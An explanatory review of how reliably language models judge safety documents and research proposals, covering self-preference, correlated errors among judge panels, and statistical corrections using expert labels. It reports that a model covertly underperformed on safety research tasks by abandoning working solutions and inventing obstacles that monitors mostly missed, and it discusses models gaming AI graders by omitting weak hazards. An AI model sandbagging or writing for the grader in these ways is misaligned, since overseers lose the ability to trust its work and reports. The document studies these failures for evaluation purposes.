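Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output, or that of related models, higher than its quality warrants. Early evidence came from Panickssery and colleagues, who had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare news summaries written by the three models and by people. The models tended to favour their own summaries. If each of two models prefers its own summaries to the other's more than half the time, they can't both be applying the same standard correctly.

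The researchers suspected that models favoured their own work because they recognised it. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better also strengthened their preference for it, roughly in proportion. This supports the hypothesis, but the researchers acknowledged that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

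A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. The researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. On mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time.

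But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs where only one answer is right, and it chooses its own in all 96. If it also chooses its own in three of the other four, 97% of its self-preference is justified (96 out of 99), but it picks the wrong answer in three of the four cases where an independent judge was most needed.

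Even that failure may not be favouritism, because a model that has misunderstood a problem may make the same mistake when it grades, and would accept the same wrong answer from anyone. A fair test would also have it grade equally wrong answers from other models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) likewise criticises early tests for mixing self-preference with real differences in quality.

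Expert documents usually have no answer key, so separating a judge's bias from real differences in quality requires quality ratings from someone else. Suppose a judge gives its own hazard analyses an average of 4.2 and another model's 3.7. If experts also give 4.2 and 3.7, the judge is right. If they give 3.7 to both, the judge has favoured itself by half a point. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish the two on their own. The experts must not know who wrote each document, because their opinions of the models could affect their ratings. Replacing the experts with a second model is risky because it may share the first one's preferences.

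*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison across two model families. People worked with GPT or Claude models to produce images, job-application messages and humorous acronyms. GPT-5 and three human raters, who did not know which model had helped, scored a sample of the results out of 5.

| Model family | GPT-5's average | Human average | Difference |
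|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Claude | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.16 |

The paper reports the second difference as 0.15, presumably because of rounding. GPT-5 was lenient towards both families, but about twice as lenient towards its own. The human raters scored the GPT work 0.12 points higher than the other family's, and GPT-5 scored it 0.29 points higher.

This is only suggestive evidence of family preference. The gap between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), the raters were members of the researchers' laboratory and agreed only weakly with one another, and the tasks were very unlike expert work. But the design is right, and the same comparison with engineers and hazard analyses would be valuable.

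In *Judging the Judges*, preferences between Gemini and Claude answers varied and did not consistently favour the judge's own model family. One possible explanation is that a judge may favour text it would have been likely to write itself, whoever produced it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests this by recording the probability the judge assigns to each answer and checking how much of the apparent family preference remains after accounting for that probability.

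Removing the author's name is sensible but may not be enough, because a judge can respond to familiar wording. Using a judge whose developer made none of the tested systems avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but models from different developers can still share errors.

Reasoning before the verdict can reduce a judge's bias or increase it. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it substantially reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers. In ProfBench, however, Wang and colleagues found that more reasoning could make a judge less even-handed between models. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 nano marked criteria as met 2.4 percentage points more often than experts did for reports by o3, another OpenAI model. At high effort, the gap rose to 5.3 points, while its scores for DeepSeek's reports stayed close to the experts'.

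### When a bias changes the ranking

A constant bias leaves a ranking intact. If a judge adds half a point to every system's score, the best system remains the best. The difference between two systems' scores is

$J_A - J_B = (E_A - E_B) + (b_A - b_B)$

where $J$ is the judge's average score for a system, $E$ is the experts' average and $b$ is the judge's bias towards that system. If the two biases are equal, they cancel. If they differ by more than the true gap, they can reverse the order. With the biases from the GPT and Claude comparison, a Claude system that was really 0.10 points ahead would appear 0.07 points behind.

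ProfBench includes judges of both kinds. GPT-4.1 was lenient towards all three systems whose reports the experts had graded, by 5.5 percentage points for o3, 4.6 for DeepSeek R1 and 5.0 for Grok 4. GPT-4.1 nano was too strict, by 14.5 points for o3 but only 2.1 and 0.7 for the other two. Suppose that experts would mark 60% of the criteria as met for o3 and 50% for Grok 4:

| Grader | o3 | Grok 4 | Apparent leader |
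|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (invented figures) | 60.0% | 50.0% | o3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.5% | 55.0% | o3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 45.5% | 49.3% | Grok 4 |

GPT-4.1 nano would rank the weaker system above the stronger one. It scored a model from its own developer most harshly, so checking only for self-preference would have missed the problem.

Wang and colleagues measure this with a bias index, which is the judge's largest offset from the experts' scores for any system minus its smallest. The index is 0.9 points for GPT-4.1 and 13.8 for GPT-4.1 nano. It deliberately excludes leniency that applies equally to every system, which makes sense for a leaderboard but not for approving documents.

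The more direct check suggested for SAFARI, comparing the judge's average score with the experts' for each system, takes a lot of expert grading. The gap in the GPT and Claude comparison was 0.17 points. If the difference between judge and expert scores varies by about one point from document to document, experts would have to grade around 270 documents per system to reduce the margin of error on the difference between two systems' biases to that size.

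## Judging safety arguments and safety research proposals without a reference

A developer needs experts' grades to measure a judge's bias, and an expert's answer to give the judge a reference for grading. Both are scarce for assurance cases and AI safety research proposals. Without a reference answer, the judge has to grade using the task, the criteria and its training.

### Why there is often nothing to compare with

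Two sound safety arguments can have little in common. One engineer might argue that a forklift is safe because a second controller checks every command to the motor. Another might argue that it is safe because an independent brake can stop it whatever the motor does. Either could be right, so neither can serve as the reference for grading the other. Matching answers to a reference is easier in SAFARI, where every entry starts from a known malfunction and scenario.

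Much of the evidence also lies outside the document. If an assurance case cites a test report to support the claim that a brake holds a loaded truck on a wet ramp, the claim is only as reliable as the report. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges: Toward The Automatic Review of GSN-compliant Assurance Cases*, mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. They had no public set of correct reviews to compare with, which they attribute to commercial and security concerns.

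Human reviewers also struggle with safety documents. They may have to find the argument in hundreds of pages, and can end up checking the presentation instead of the reasoning. A model that reads 500 pages in minutes could help with that. It is less clear that it can help find a hazard nobody listed, which is the worst fault a safety document can have.

### How an omission escapes the judge

Suppose the forklift has four serious hazards: it may reverse into a worker, drop its load, roll away when parked, or accelerate without a command on the wet ramp. The manufacturer has good evidence that it has dealt with the first three, but it has tested the fourth only on a dry floor.

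One author writes an assurance case that covers all four hazards and cites the inadequate test. Another leaves out the acceleration hazard and everything connected with it. The judge sees only the document and checks whether each hazard has adequate evidence.

| | Full case | Case with the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed | 4 | 3 |
| Listed hazards with adequate evidence | 3 | 3 |
| Score from the document alone | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
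| Score against the four real hazards | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Omitting a hazard that has weak evidence raises the score, because the judge divides by the number of hazards in the document. An author who deleted every such hazard would get full marks. The judge should divide by the number of hazards that exist, but the document does not contain that number.

Adding the question "Is the list of hazards complete?" helps only partly, because the judge then has to do its own hazard analysis. A capable model would probably list unintended acceleration, since any powered vehicle can have that fault. But it could not identify the ramp if the author had left that out too. With a site plan and the design documents, it might identify the ramp, so these may help the judge more than a longer rubric would.

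The deletion test suggested for length bias would also show whether a judge detects omissions, but only if it removes every trace of the deleted material. If it deletes the acceleration hazard from the argument but leaves the hazard's test report in the list of evidence, the judge can find the gap by spotting a report that supports nothing. The test would then measure whether the judge detects inconsistencies, and judges are probably better at that than at detecting omissions, as the plainly mismatched experiments in SoundnessBench suggest.

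### Four models review four assurance cases

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of models as reviewers of assurance cases. They used published cases written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a tree diagram in which a top claim rests on smaller claims and these rest on evidence. The systems included a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, part of a self-driving car and a messaging server. The researchers converted each diagram to structured text, then asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review it against four criteria from the GSN standard:

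- **Argument comprehension:** whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence.
- **Well-formedness:** whether the structure is free of errors such as circular arguments, unsupported claims and duplicate labels.
- **Expressive sufficiency:** whether the text is complete and unambiguous enough to understand.
- **Argument criticism and defeat:** whether the premises justify the conclusion, or a counter-argument (a "defeater") undermines it.

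The standard puts these in order of difficulty, and only the last asks whether the argument is good enough.

The models received three types of prompt. The plain one described the notation and the criterion. The second added steps for reporting each problem and suggesting a remedy, and the third also included an example of a human review. Five runs of each combination of four models, four cases, four criteria and three prompts produced 960 reviews.

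Each review included a score from 1 (no faults) to 5 (totally flawed). The models gave similar average scores, all between 2.5 and 3.75. But Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative for 9 of the 12 combinations of criterion and prompt.

A negative kappa means that the models matched less often than chance would predict. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had quite different ideas of quality. That may be right, but a difference in strictness can produce the same result. Suppose three judges give every case a 3 and a fourth gives every case a 4. Half of the possible pairs of judges match. Since 75% of all the scores are 3s and 25% are 4s, the expected share of matches is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and

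$\kappa = \dfrac{0.5 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} = -0.33$

Something like this probably happened, because DeepSeek-R1 was usually the harshest judge and the two lowest kappas came from combinations in which the models' averages differed by at least a full point. Fleiss' kappa also gives no credit for near misses, and each value comes from only four assurance cases, so the numbers are weak evidence about why the models disagreed. They still give no reason to expect the same verdict if a company switched judges.

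### Detailed reviews that were only moderately useful

Two of the researchers agreed on guidelines for rating the quality of the reviews, and one of them then rated all 960, again from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table shows the published ratings for the prompt with steps and an example, averaged over the four criteria.

| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
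| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

All four models explained their criticisms in detail, but the criticisms were only moderately useful to somebody developing the case. The reviews were worse with the plain prompt, where usefulness ranged from 3.15 to 4.65. The paper ranks the models by the average of the three ratings, which hides the gap between detail and usefulness.

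These ratings do not measure agreement with experts, because nobody compared the models' reviews with expert reviews of the same cases. One co-author's opinion of a review also can't show how many faults the review missed.

Some of the flaws that the models missed were visible in the text, however. The pump's case includes a claim that the designers have mitigated overinfusion (too much of the drug), with no argument or evidence to support it. DeepSeek-R1 found this gap and suggested adding test results. The case also uses the label G3 twice, once for overinfusion and once for underinfusion. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both claims lacked support, although the one about underinfusion had evidence. All four models sometimes overlooked unsupported claims, and none reliably found every duplicate label.

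These faults should be the easiest to find, because spotting them takes no knowledge of pumps. Newer models would probably do much better. More detailed instructions also made some results worse. Three of the models could spot elements that broke the notation's naming rules with the plain prompt, but sometimes missed them when given steps to follow.

On expressive sufficiency, the models often criticised a case for relying on outside documents that they had not received. Yu and colleagues count these criticisms as mistakes because professionals on the project would have the documents. A judge without such documents needs the option to answer "cannot assess".

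DeepSeek-R1's challenge to the self-driving case has a similar limit. The challenge was that two claims about deployment relied on the same operational test logs, which might not cover both design and operation adequately. It is sensible for a reviewer to follow this up, but they would have to read the logs to tell whether the argument fails.

### NASA's objections and the case for assistants

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center survey 14 works on using language models to write or assess assurance arguments. They conclude that none of the works had demonstrated that the approach was effective.

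Only eight of the works described a test of effectiveness. Some quizzed a model about the notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. One group asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider and reported that it had completely identified more than half. Graydon and Lehman object that such examples were published before the models' training ended, so a model might be repeating its training data. The examples were also small and academic, and they left out much of what real certification requires.

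This criticism still applies in part to the later study by Yu and colleagues. The study included some recent cases to reduce the risk that models had been trained on them, but its cases were still small, with 24 to 76 elements each.

Graydon and Lehman also argue that models reproduce patterns whether or not the result is true, and so will do poorly in unusual situations. That objection has weakened as models have improved, but their point about human supervision still holds. Checking a model's output is a different task from doing the analysis, and they note that nobody knows how well people do that checking. Automation may also tempt reviewers to take short cuts in the thinking, which is the hard part of a review and the reason for doing one.

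Yu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, that models can assist reviewers but not replace them. There is a good case for this, because an assistant that finds one real gap is useful even if it misses five others, and a false alarm usually wastes only the time it takes to dismiss it. A judge that approves the document by itself, however, has to be right that everything it doesn't flag is sound.

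Whether a model helps a reviewer depends on how the reviewer responds to it. Suppose that a reviewer working alone finds 70% of the faults, a model finds 40%, and their successes are independent. Together they find 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 82%. If the reviewer relies on the model and becomes less careful, finding only 50%, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%, the same as the reviewer would have found alone.

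An experiment could test this by having engineers review cases with planted faults, some with a model's comments and some without. It should also test Graydon and Lehman's suggestion of giving people a checklist of common defeaters. If a checklist works as well as a model, it would be cheaper and easier to inspect.

### Choosing between AI safety research proposals

A research proposal has no reference because nobody yet knows how the research will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

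Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals. Four of them scored each set of three on a scale from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

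Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of researchers from the other pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences in which a researcher reported strong confidence, but stayed near chance for less confident preferences.

To get clearer labels, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which the same researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels.

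The estimate for human performance is 77%. For many pairs, no researcher outside the labeller's discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from those who had scored it and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible, they found 83% agreement. Both figures come from unusually clear-cut pairs, so they do not show how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general.

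### How the models scored

The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The real interval is probably wider, because some proposals appear in several pairs.

The best of 19 results is also more likely to be a lucky one. If all 19 models guessed independently, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one would score 60% or more. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, which is some evidence that it did better than guessing, but its lead over the other models could easily be luck.

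The models may have done badly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, although the researchers' rubric excluded this. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs written for the same question. A judge of hazard analyses could make a similar mistake by preferring a document that fully meets the request over one that identifies a danger the requester did not anticipate.

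Baig and colleagues also asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important and, separately, which was more novel. The models' answers on importance correlated at 0.56 to 0.83 with their own preferences, but at only 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers' labels. Their answers on novelty correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' labels, but were nearly unrelated to their own preferences. The novelty answers therefore contained information about the experts' choices that the models' preferences mostly didn't reflect. A rubric that gave novelty more weight might make a judge agree more with these researchers, though it would need testing on new pairs.

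### Objections to TASTE

A fair objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information. The schedule allowed the researchers about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the literature. Baig and colleagues' analysis of 129 disagreements partly supports this objection. The main cause was that a researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of them, and that a researcher did not know of relevant earlier work in 9%. More time would resolve many of these disagreements, but it would help less with the 23% in which researchers had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave.

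The researchers also had an advantage in the comparison because they discussed the proposals and the models did not. The 77% figure is for researchers after discussion, and researchers working alone barely agreed. A fairer test might have several models discuss the proposals before giving a verdict.

The selection of proposals may have made the task harder for models in particular. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals per question, graded them and kept 20, and further model-based selection reduced these to three. Researchers therefore saw few proposals that a model could easily recognise as bad, so the benchmark may underestimate how well a judge would sort unfiltered proposals.

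Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, a score has to fall below about 40% to be clearly worse than guessing. A score that low would suggest that the model consistently preferred something the researchers disliked, such as answers that stick closely to the question.

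This is hard to reconcile with InsightPro, where GPT-6 Astra's scores for AI research ideas had a correlation of 0.59 with experts' scores. If scores are normally distributed, a model with that correlation would pick the idea that experts scored higher from a random pair about 70% of the time. The filtering may explain some of the difference. The subject may too, because the value of a safety proposal often depends on guesses about AI systems that do not exist yet. A model's success at judging research ideas in general is therefore weak evidence that it can judge safety research.

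### Financial advice and overt harm

Judges without a reference also seem less dependable when a danger is not obvious. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, published in May 2026, compared two groups of requests. The first group was for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, and the second concerned violence and other overt harms. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses, and six judges assessed them on criteria that included safety, helpfulness and warnings.

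The researchers translated each request and response into five other languages. Translation does not change whether a response is safe, so a consistent judge should give the same verdict in all six languages. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha across languages for whether the response was safe.

| Judge | Regulated advice and decisions | Overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
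| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Command A | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | undefined | 0.50 |

All five judges with alpha values for both overt harm and advice were more consistent on overt harm. Part of the gap comes from how alpha is calculated. Command A gave matching verdicts on advice about 99% of the time, but its alpha was low because nearly all of those verdicts were the same label. GPT-4o mini, which was judging its own responses, used the same label throughout, so its verdicts were perfectly consistent but did not distinguish between responses, and alpha could not be calculated.

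The judges also disagreed about what "safe" meant. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the others were more permissive. A clearer rubric could settle that disagreement. The study did not compare the verdicts with human labels, so it shows that the judges were inconsistent but not which of them was right. A hazard analysis is more like the financial advice, because a dangerous analysis can read exactly like a good one.

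### When a model wrote the document

If one model writes a safety document and another judges it, both may miss the same things. Suppose the writer's analysis omits 10 hazards. A judge that detects 80% of omissions would miss 2. If the judge was trained on much the same material as the writer and detects only 20% of these particular omissions, it would miss 8.

This makes the deletion test less reassuring. If a developer deletes hazards that a model listed, the test only covers hazards that models can think of. A better test would use hazards that the writing model missed and engineers later found. None of the studies described here ran that test on safety documents, so the size of the problem is unknown.

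Fluent writing makes proposals harder to judge. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in a real selection round for AI safety projects without telling the reviewers. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The researchers had picked the two from 40 candidates, so they were not typical model output. The researchers attribute the middling rank partly to real quality and partly to the limits of a quick human review.

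Training may also encourage a model to write for the grader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will regard highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but if it is right, a model could learn to leave out weakly supported hazards because documents without them score better, as in the forklift example, even if no one intended it.

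A judge might also work less carefully because the subject is safety. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks when they were presented as safety research, compared with about 16% when the same kind of work was presented as capabilities research. It sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles without disclosing it, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

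OpenAI did not test judging. The drop also coincided with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which could arise over teaching models to evade monitors but are unlikely over a forklift's brakes. Still, the finding is a reason to check judges for a similar drop. A developer could give a judge the same flawed documents twice, once as part of a safety review and once as ordinary technical editing, and compare how many flaws it reports each time.

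## Panels of judges, expert samples and referral to human reviewers

The simplest response to an unreliable judge is to run it several times and average the scores. Like averaging over many documents, this reduces random error, and nine runs cut it to a third. But if the judge misses the wet ramp on every run, averaging won't correct the error. A panel of different models can do better if they make different mistakes.

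### How much a panel adds

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. On two of the three main test sets, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct.

Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

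$n_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\bar{\phi}}$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the first set the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Five of them were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

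On one of the three sets, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. The best single judge scored 71.8% on that set and beat the panel on the other two (84.2% to 77.7%, and 91.2% to 88.7%). But finding the best judge requires labelled examples, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice for a developer who has none.

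People often disagreed about these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Such readings don't fully explain the overlap, because even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. These were all short classification tasks, and the figure for hazard analyses could be higher or lower.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

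*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this trend, since accurate models would all be marked wrong on the same questions.

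*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable, and that judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate when the questions were multiple choice (51% to 41%). The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Excluding a model from judging its own work therefore doesn't remove the bias.

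For safety documents, the worst shared error is an omission that every judge misses. Suppose three judges each miss 30% of omissions. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same omission only 2.7% of the time. But if no current model can detect 20% of omissions, and each judge independently misses an eighth of the rest, each judge still misses 30% while all three miss the same 20.2%, and adding more judges could not reduce that below 20%.

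### Three judges and the same answers

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, November 2026) audits safety benchmarks and includes a small test of judges. Two models had answered everyday questions about photographs, half of which showed a dangerous situation. In one case, the user asked for camera settings to photograph trains while standing on the track. Three judges read the questions and answers, without the photographs, and decided whether each answer contained a refusal or any kind of warning. On the same 600 answers, GPT-6.1 Sol found a refusal or warning in 48.8%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 36.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 26.2%.

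Most of the gap between these rates seems to reflect a difference in strictness. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77% of answers, and the most they could have agreed on was 77.4%, because their rates differ by 22.6 points. GPT-6.1 Sol must therefore have flagged nearly every answer that Claude flagged. Claude apparently counted only the clearer warnings.

Two people then labelled 100 of the answers and agreed with each other almost perfectly. Their labels matched the judges' majority label on 94% and 96% of answers, GPT-6.1 Sol's on 98% and 96%, and Claude's on 85% and 87%. The majority was no better than GPT-6.1 Sol alone. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest rate and was the closest to the people, so discarding it as an outlier would have made the results worse.

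Disagreement between the judges was still informative. Whenever all three agreed, both people agreed with them. On the 18 answers that split the judges, one person sided with the majority 67% of the time and the other 78%. Sending split decisions to a person would have worked well here, but the judges only had to decide whether the text contained a warning, which is an easy question. None of them could tell whether an answer had missed the danger in the photograph, which is closer to what a safety reviewer needs to know.

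### Correcting a pass rate

Experts can measure a judge's strictness by grading some of the same documents, and a developer can then correct the judge's overall pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a large collection of hazard entries. Among entries that experts have also graded, it passes 95% of those the experts accept (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of those they reject (its specificity).

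If $\theta$ is the share that experts would accept, the judge's pass rate $p$ combines good entries that it passes with bad ones that it passes by mistake:

$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a formula that epidemiologists have long used to correct disease rates for errors in a test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judges:

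$\theta = \dfrac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \dfrac{0.80 + 0.70 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} = \dfrac{0.50}{0.65} \approx 0.77$

The corrected rate is 77%. For 1,000 entries, the figures work out as follows.

| | Experts would accept | Experts would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 731 | 69 | 800 |
| Judge rejects | 38 | 162 | 200 |
| Total | 769 | 231 | 1,000 |

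The judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so its pass rate is only three points too high. But 69 of the 800 entries it passed are bad, and the correction can't be used to tell which ones, so it doesn't help an engineer who has to approve a particular analysis.

The correction also magnifies errors, since dividing by 0.65 turns a one-point error in the pass rate into one of about 1.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For the average judge in SoundnessBench, which also approved most of the unsound proposals, the denominator would be 0.918 + 0.260 − 1 = 0.178, and a one-point error would become 5.6 points.

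A further assumption is that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across all the documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, applies rates measured on 164 labelled pairs to 65,704 pairs and acknowledges this assumption as a limitation.

The assumption is especially doubtful when a developer uses one set of expert grades to compare two systems. Suppose experts would accept 77% of entries from both A and B, but B's mistakes are more fluent, so the judge's specificity is 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B. The judge will pass about 85% of B's entries. Correcting that figure with A's specificity gives 84%, so B will appear seven points better than A even though experts would accept the same share of entries from each.

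### Correcting an average score

For scores on a scale, a method called prediction-powered inference does a similar job. The judge scores a large number of documents. Experts and the judge both score a smaller random sample from the same source, and the average difference between them corrects the judge's average:

$\text{estimate} = \bar{J}_N + \overline{(E - J)}_n$

Here $\bar{J}_N$ is the judge's mean score on $N$ documents, and the other term is the mean, over $n$ other documents, of the expert's score minus the judge's. Suppose the judge averages 3.9 on 1,000 documents, and experts average 0.4 lower than the judge on a random 100. The estimate is 3.9 − 0.4 = 3.5.

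Experts must grade a random sample of the documents. If they grade only those the judge scored lowest, the average difference between their scores and the judge's will be wrong for the rest.

The developer could instead ignore the judge and average the experts' 100 scores. Whether the judge's scores improve on this depends on the variance of the estimate:

$\text{variance} = \dfrac{\text{Var}(J)}{N} + \dfrac{\text{Var}(E - J)}{n}$

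The experts' average alone has a variance of $\text{Var}(E)/n$. With many judge scores, the first term is small, so the method needs fewer expert labels if the gap between expert and judge varies less than the experts' scores do. A constant gap does no harm, however large. If a judge always scored exactly 0.4 too high, one expert grade would be enough to find the correction.

The next table shows how many expert grades would give the same precision without a judge, assuming a standard deviation of 1 point for the experts' scores and 0.8 for the judge's. The tuned version gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative, and it never does worse than the experts alone if the weight is well chosen.

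| Correlation between judge and experts | Value of 100 expert grades, basic method | Value of 100 expert grades, tuned method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 236 | 239 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 129 |
| 0.3 | 82 | 109 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the basic method is worse than ignoring the judge. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing sample sizes in advance. When the judge's scores carry no information, these formulas reduce to the usual ones for expert labels alone.

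The method also works for pass rates, with a pass scored as 1 and a fail as 0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out both approaches. In the pass-rate example, suppose experts grade 150 random entries and the judge grades 1,000 others. The 95% margin of error is about ±6.7 points from the experts' grades alone, ±8.1 from the sensitivity and specificity formula, and ±5.2 from tuned prediction-powered inference. The formula is therefore less precise here than using no judge at all. It makes more sense when the expert-graded set isn't random, for example because the developer deliberately filled it with bad entries.

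Correcting individual scores is harder. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading*, a separate adjustment for each course reduced ChatGPT's average error on new student answers from 1.62 to 1.22 points out of 15, but errors of about three points were still possible.

### The limit on saving expert labels

However many documents the judge scores, tuned prediction-powered inference can't multiply the value of the expert labels by more than

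$\dfrac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. At 0.69, the median correlation in the healthcare review, the most a developer could gain is a factor of about 1.9.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a more general limit for pass-or-fail grading. Let $b$ be the share of a system's documents that deserve to pass, and $a$ the share on which the judge's verdict is correct. If

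$0.5 \le a \le b$

then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. In other words, when the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, its scores can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

For example, suppose that 100 of a system's 1,000 entries are bad and that the judge makes 100 errors. In the most useful case, it catches all 100 bad entries and wrongly rejects 100 good ones. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and the expert labels are worth at most 1.8 times as much. In the least useful case, the judge passes every entry, which also produces 100 errors and 90% agreement but saves no expert labels.

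The proof assumes that experts grade a random sample and that the correction is unbiased. It covers methods that use only the scores and don't model how the scores depend on each document. Comparing $a$ with $b$ is a fair comparison of ability only if judging is about as hard as the task itself. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the corresponding limit for prediction-powered inference rises from two to four.

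In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that the gain usually stayed below two, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the system it judged. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express its uncertainty as a probability helped slightly. Dividing the documents into groups before choosing the expert sample also rarely gained more than a factor of two.

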